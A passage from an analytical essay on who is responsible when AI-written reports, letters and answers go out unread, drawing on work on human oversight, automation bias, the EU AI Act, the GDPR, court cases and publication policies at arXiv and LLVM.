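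Elish's account of aircraft autopilots is a closer parallel to AI text. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the automation handed control to the crew as designed, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Because the autopilot had met its standard, she argues, the crew was the only part of the system left to blame. A software company that tells its customers to check every output gains similar protection, because any error that reaches a reader then counts as a customer's failure to check.

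The case for blaming signers is still serious. A person who expects blame has a reason to read, and nobody can punish or shame a program. Elish herself says it is reasonable to hold people accountable because society can't hold machines accountable in the same way. A manager reviewing a report also has more freedom than a pilot with four minutes to save a plane, because she can leave the report until morning. Whether her signature makes her a crumple zone depends on whether she had the time to find a fault and the power to stop the report.

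Some automated systems have no crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. After months of inquiries, investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. An invented quotation in a published report fits that pattern, because the signer's name is on the cover, while the quota that kept her from reading the text may appear only in an internal email.

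### Why other responsible people stay hidden

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm caused by computers. She later revisited them with Cooper and colleagues, and all four apply to unread text.

When many people contribute to an outcome, often none of them seems responsible. For example, one employee wrote the instructions for the model, another chose the model, an executive set the quota and the manager signed. People also treat bugs as unavoidable. Somebody still decided how much checking to do, even if every language model may sometimes invent facts. People can also blame the computer, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Finally, software companies can own a product and use its terms of service to deny liability for what it does.

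Matthias argues that sometimes nobody has enough control to deserve blame, whereas Nissenbaum worries that people who do deserve blame fail to come forward, either because the situation is confusing or because they are avoiding blame. Nissenbaum's explanation seems better for most cases of unread text, because somebody decided how many reports to produce, how many people to hire and what a signature would mean, and the company can usually find out who.

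### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet in order to reduce risk:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which rules out someone too exhausted or bored to pay attention.
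- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

They argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that if a company designs a job in which nobody could know enough to catch an error, it can't fairly blame the person in that job for missing one.

Taken literally, the second condition requires the overseer to actually have sufficient knowledge, so a manager could escape responsibility by never opening the reports. The phrase "epistemic access" suggests a more sensible reading, under which she is responsible if she could have obtained the knowledge. If we keep the literal reading, we can hold her responsible only by applying the test to the moment she decided not to read.

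Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and allow that several people can be responsible for the same risk. An executive who meets the first three conditions doesn't become less responsible because the manager meets them too.

### Four people who passed on unread text

The table applies these conditions to four people. Three sign 500 two-page reports, and the fourth forwards an AI-written answer to a colleague.

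| Person | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs 500 unread in a month, by choice | Yes | Within her reach | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has to sign 500 in a day | Little | Mostly out of reach | Strained | Often |
| Reads a random 5% each month | Yes | Of the process, and of the reports she reads | Yes | Yes |
| Forwards a text that looks checked | Yes | Knows she hasn't read it | Yes | Doubtful |

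The manager who has 21 hours a month to read the reports but uses them for something else is answerable for the reports and for her decision not to read them. Her best defence is that her time did more good elsewhere, since 490 of the 500 reports were fine. That defence is good if the errors are trivial, since finding typos isn't worth 21 hours, but weak if an error can cost a customer his savings. One test is whether she would be willing to tell the recipients that she hadn't read their reports.

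Liability is a separate matter, and her employer is the natural party to compensate the customer because it sells the reports and can insure against mistakes. The employer may then have a fair complaint against her, since it gave her the time to read. She still owes the customer an explanation of how the error got through, even after he is paid.

If the same 500 reports are due in one day, a manager who reads for six hours gets through 144 of them. She has responsibility without authority, because she fails at her job if she refuses to sign what she can't check and takes the blame for the errors if she signs everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight jobs satisfying could encourage good intentions, but that wouldn't give her the fifteen more hours she needs to read the rest.

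A person asked to sign an AI-generated report might still be able to reject it. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reject button comes close to that if her employer just sends the report to somebody else to sign. They also warn that making people justify their decisions can backfire. If she has to explain overriding the system but not approving its output, she may approve reports she ought to stop.

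An experiment on drones suggests how such a job might feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered each person six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and they could also reject them all. People offered a single action felt less responsible for a crash than people offered two or more. They didn't shift responsibility onto the system's developer, whom the groups rated about equally responsible. People rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2% of decisions.

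Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. In the last emergency they simulated, every available action led to a crash, yet people with six options still felt more responsible afterwards than people with one. More worryingly, an employer might therefore be able to make a manager feel responsible by giving her two buttons, even if neither would prevent the harm. The study measured feelings in a simulation with no real consequences, so it can't show who deserves blame.

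The manager with the quota bears some of the blame. She can tell her employer that she can't read 500 reports in a day, spend her six hours on the riskiest ones and refuse to state that she has read the rest. If she does none of this, she is answerable for her silence and for any false statement she signed. Perhaps her employer would have replaced her with somebody who signed everything. That weakens the claim that she caused the harm, but she still controlled what she signed.

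Whoever set the quota is mainly answerable for the unread text, because that person had the power to change the quota and could have calculated that the reading takes 21 hours. The employer should also bear the cost, because it gained from the speed. If it makes the reviewer pay instead, it is using her to shield itself.

An employee who forwards a text presents a different problem. Suppose a colleague asks her whether the company can leave a supplier's contract early. She gives the contract to an AI system and forwards its answer, that the company can leave with thirty days' notice. The colleague assumes she has checked the answer and cancels the contract.

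The responsibility-gap argument hardly helps her. She may not know what the answer says, but she knows she hasn't read it and that he will probably think she has. She is at fault for letting him rely on a check that never happened, even if the answer is correct. She could have avoided most of that fault by adding "I haven't checked this". Her best defence is that forwarding a text, such as a newsletter, doesn't always imply having read it. But a direct reply to a colleague's question is normally a stronger sign that the sender has read what they sent.

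She owes him an explanation of what she did, and he may owe one to the supplier or to his manager for cancelling a contract without reading it. The company initially bears the loss because the contract is in its name. If every employee forwarded unread text and everybody knew it, nobody would be deceived, but each recipient would have to do all the checking himself.

### Can a sample justify text that nobody can explain?

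A manager who reads a random 5% of her 500 monthly reports reads 25 a month, or 300 a year. If she finds no faults in a year, the rule of three suggests that the fault rate is below about 1%, or five faulty reports a month. This assumes that the system hasn't changed and that she notices every fault.

There is a good case for an overseer who reads only a sample of the reports. She knows roughly how often they are wrong, and she can compare that with the errors human writers make and with the work of reading more. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know only enough to achieve her objectives. If her objective is to keep serious errors below 1%, a good sample may tell her enough. They also suggest that giving people a subset of outputs to review can help them understand those outputs better, because they have fewer to study. People already accept sampling for bolts and medicines, and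 they don't consider a manufacturer negligent merely because it didn't test every pill.

The objection is that a report, unlike a pill, contains claims about someone or reasons given to him. Suppose the 500 texts are letters about housing benefit, and one of them wrongly refuses a man's application. If he asks why, the manager can say that the process is right at least 99% of the time. That may be an excellent reason for using the process, but it isn't a reason for refusing *him*. If his letter wasn't among the 25, nobody at the office had such a reason in mind when it went out.

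She can repair much of this. If he complains, she can read his letter, check it against the rules and either defend the refusal or withdraw it. From then on, somebody can answer for the letter. But she only worked out her explanation after the letter went out, and he has already spent weeks without the money. Applicants who trust the letter and never complain don't get even this late review.

Reading a sample of the texts can justify the process that produces them, yet leave nobody able to explain an individual text when it goes out. This hardly matters for 500 product descriptions, as long as somebody corrects mistakes when customers point them out. Sampling can also be acceptable for routine reports if the recipients know about it and can easily reach a person who will read theirs. It is much harder to defend for a letter that takes something away from its recipient, because the recipient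 is entitled to assume that somebody had a reason. People should read those letters in full, however good the sample looks.

In all these uses, the company should be liable for the faults that its sample was expected to miss. It decided how many reports to leave unread and saved money by doing so, while the recipients had no say. If it accepts a 1% fault rate, it can estimate the cost of about five bad reports a month and set the money aside. The manager can then answer for the design of the sample and for what she found in it, without paying for errors in reports that the company never gave her time to read.

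## What laws and professional rules demand of the human reviewer

Few laws require anyone to read a refusal letter before it goes out, however strong the moral case for doing so. Some rules only require a person to take part in the decision. Others require that someone be able to step in, or that someone actually examine the text. An employer can usually prove that a person was present, but proving that she read anything is much harder.

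### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14, the main rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, doesn't apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring or credit scoring (listed in Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission once estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system that writes market reports for a company's board normally wouldn't count as high-risk.

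Article 14 requires the company that provides the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* takes this to mean that a human must be able to override the system, not that one must be present. On that reading, Article 14 alone might not prevent a benefits office from sending AI-written refusals unread, as long as a competent official could have stopped them.

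But people often don't use their power to override an AI system. The same paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, although they were free to disagree with the system.

The Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that the provision will achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and it depends on people's motivation and working conditions as well as on design. For example, a provider that warns about the bias in its manual still can't stop an employer from giving one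 official 500 letters a day to review.

The duty is also hard to enforce. To show that an official deferred too much to the system, an authority would need to know what she should have decided, which is often uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. That would help, since training and instructions alone don't prevent the bias.

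Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, and that may be the best argument in the Act against a quota that reviewers can't meet. But the Act doesn't define how much time is enough.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the record-keeping duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. An entry that reads "approved, 14:02" is one example. Better evidence would be the number of letters each official handled, the hours she had and how many planted errors she caught. An authority should also ask how the office chose the letters she saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services,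 points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

### AI text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) of the same Act comes much closer to requiring that somebody read the text, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

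Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), this rule covers texts such as a weather institute's storm warning on social media or a listed company's report to investors on its website, but not internal documents, private correspondence or a consultant's advice to a client. The market report is therefore outside the rule, as are most emails and chatbot answers.

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. If one AI system writes an article, another reviews it and an editor only corrects the grammar, the publisher has to label it. The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. The Louisiana lawyer made this kind of mistake when he filed Claude's corrections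 without reading them, although the rule doesn't apply to court filings.

The paperwork is much less demanding than the definition. A voluntary code of practice, also from the European Commission (2026), lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff they use for review. They don't have to document the review of individual texts.

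Yet under the guidelines, merely having an editorial policy isn't enough for the exemption. The guidelines and the code don't strictly contradict each other, because following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A company can have a policy that its staff don't follow. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material.

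There is a reasonable case for the code's approach. A register of individual reviews would burden small publishers and might contain only rows of ticks, which prove little. The required description of staff could help an authority identify publishers with too few reviewers to read everything, without opening an article. Suppose a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day, each 800 words long, and its policy mentions two reviewers. Reading those 240,000 words would take nearly three full-time people, even without any fact-checking. If the policy listed ten reviewers, the same calculation would show only that they could have read everything.

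### Decisions about people under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and already applies. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An obvious way around this is to have an employee approve whatever the system decides.

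Regulators have tried to close that loophole. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from EU data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator warned that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must weigh the other relevant information, but she doesn't have to read every word.

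Both regulators also treat very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated. That's weak evidence when errors are rare, for the same reason that Anthropic's 97% approval rate was. A reviewer who knows about the test could reject a few sound letters to look independent. Checking whether she rejects the letters that contain errors would be a better test.

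In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court considered how much influence the score had rather than who made the final decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Without this rule, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the bank might not have known how the score was calculated.

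The judgment may also matter for AI-written text. If officials refuse benefits nearly every time an AI-written assessment recommends refusal, the assessment could count as the decision even though an official signs each letter. The court ruled on a numerical score, so judges may not extend the rule to prose, but the reasoning makes it risky for an organisation to rely on a signature alone.

### When reading creates liability

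Some laws give distributors a reason not to read what they distribute, because their liability can depend on what they knew. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a bookseller was convicted of stocking an obscene book under a Los Angeles ordinance that applied even if he didn't know what was in it. The US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, reasoning that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he hadn't read would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well.

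The court didn't make ignorance a complete defence. It left open whether a state could sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further. It also noted that prosecutors can prove a bookseller knew what was in a book without a witness who saw him read it.

Early internet companies faced a similar problem. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookseller and found it not liable for a newsletter it carried, because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online and no reason to know that it might be defamatory. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it had advertised its control over content and used screening software and moderators. Prodigy had argued that it couldn't review 60,000 messages a day. If the messages averaged 100 words, reading them all would have taken about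 70 full-time readers.

Before 1996, a cautious online service could conclude that it was safer not to read what its users posted. Congress removed most of that incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of what other people post. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

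The logic of *Prodigy* mostly wouldn't discourage a company from sampling its own AI system's messages, because the company already answers for them. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's reply even though no employee had read it. A company that sends a million messages in its own name is their publisher whether or not it reads 300 of them. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the company, since it covers information from "another" provider, although how the law applies to AI-generated text isn't settled.

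The more realistic worry is that a customer's lawyer could use the sample's results against a company that ignored them. But a company can't safely defend itself by saying it never looked, just as a manager can't by never asking about the fault rate. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive not to sample when liability requires actual knowledge, or when they don't intend to fix what they find.

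Platforms that host other people's AI text are closer to Prodigy's position. The EU's Digital Services Act lets a host that voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith keep its protection from liability. Lawmakers could protect sampling audits similarly, as long as the protection didn't cover faults a company found and ignored.

### Journals, arXiv and open-source projects

Professional rules are often stricter than the law about reading, but the bodies that set them have fewer ways to check compliance. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose standards many medical journals follow, requires every author to draft or critically review the work, approve the final version, and accept accountability for it. The committee bars chatbots from authorship because they can't take responsibility, and it tells authors to review AI output carefully. Authors usually show that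 they have complied by signing a statement, which they can do without having read the paper.

arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, holds each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, whatever tool produced them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check AI output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", and the penalty is a one-year ban, as 404 Media reported. An invented reference is enough, according to CERN Courier (2026), and so is a leftover note in which the model tells the author to insert the actual data. Some authors who want to return after the ban must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times.

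The high threshold protects careful authors from false accusations. But arXiv therefore punishes only visible signs of not checking, so an author who submits a fluent paragraph with real references without reading it is unlikely to be punished. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts support the ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale.

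arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but not when a paper has thousands of them. In that case it would ask the research collaboration to identify whoever posted the paper without clearance. This is sensible, because nobody expects 3,000 physicists to check every reference. But it also shows that a rule making everyone responsible for everything is hard to apply literally once the group is large enough.

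The clearest duty to read comes from LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code or text before they ask other members to review it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and review bots that post comments nobody has checked. The stated reason is that unread output leaves the project's maintainers to do the reading that the contributor skipped.

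LLVM mainly tests whether contributors can answer questions about their work. A contributor could paste the questions into a chatbot, but the maintainers don't have to prove that she did. They can ask her to justify the contribution, and if reviewing it still takes more effort than it's worth, moderators can lock the discussion. This works because an open-source project has no obligation to accept anyone's code. A benefits office, by contrast, can't turn away an applicant just because it suspects that one of its officials didn't read the file.

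### Whether any rule limits the workload

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, finds repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do. Yet neither these rules nor the lawyers' duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing sets a reading speed, a minimum time per page or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer.

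| Rule | What a person must do | Usual evidence | Limit on volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand and override the system | Design, training, logs | None |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Examine the substance, unless the text has a label | Written policy, responsible person or company | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Authority to change it, some disagreement | None |
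| Medical journals | Draft the work or critically review it | Signed statement | None |
| arXiv | Check AI output | No obvious sign of unchecked text | Two new papers a month per author |
| LLVM | Read and review all of it | Answers to questions | None |

arXiv's limit applies to all papers, whether or not the author used AI, and it limits what people submit rather than what they review. An early draft of LLVM's policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS. The final version only advises them to start with small contributions that they fully understand. The AI Act does specify a number of people in one case. When a high-risk system identifies somebody remotely, for instance from a camera image, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't specify how long they must look.

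The law can limit how much a reviewer reads, as it already does in US laboratories that screen cervical smears. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, and require at least eight hours for that many, or almost five minutes per slide. Within that maximum, a supervisor sets each examiner's limit based on performance. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that examiners classified as negative, including some chosen at random.

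If a similar rule limited reviewers of AI text to 86,400 words a day, an official asked to sign 500 two-page letters in one day would have 300,000 words to read. Her quota would be illegal, and an inspector could tell from the letter counts alone. But texts vary more than slides do, and ten pages of standard wording need less attention than one page of calculations. An employer could also divide the letters among four people who don't read them either, or stop using reviewers wherever the law doesn't require them. A limit therefore can't make anyone read, but it would put the duty on whoever sets the quota.

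### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably do any of what these policies expect. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

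In Green's view, oversight policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to use or sell the system. An oversight rule helps them shift the blame by making a junior employee the official safeguard.

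He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without democratic approval.

One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because operators do catch some errors and better design can help. They cite a method in which a system proposes a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this made the combined decisions of the person and the system more accurate. The method is harder to apply to a 40-page report, which has no short list of possible versions.

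Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions of outcomes that a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Text should be easier to oversee than a risk score, at least when the reviewer can check its claims, as a manager can check last year's sales. But the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts even though the faults were within their own field, which weakens this argument.

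One could also argue that someone refused a benefit needs a person who can hear their objection and reverse the decision. Green doesn't claim that simply abandoning human oversight is enough. He objects to the assumption that oversight makes a doubtful system acceptable, and here the arithmetic supports him. If 5% of an agency's letters are wrong and its reviewers catch a third of those, 3.3% still go out wrong. The agency can't defend that 3.3% by pointing to its reviewers, because those are the errors left after their review.

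Under his proposal, an agency could write its justification as mechanically as an official approves a letter, and the public may not read it either. A requirement to publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in a test would be harder to meet with paperwork alone, though the agency would still have some influence over how hard the errors were to spot.
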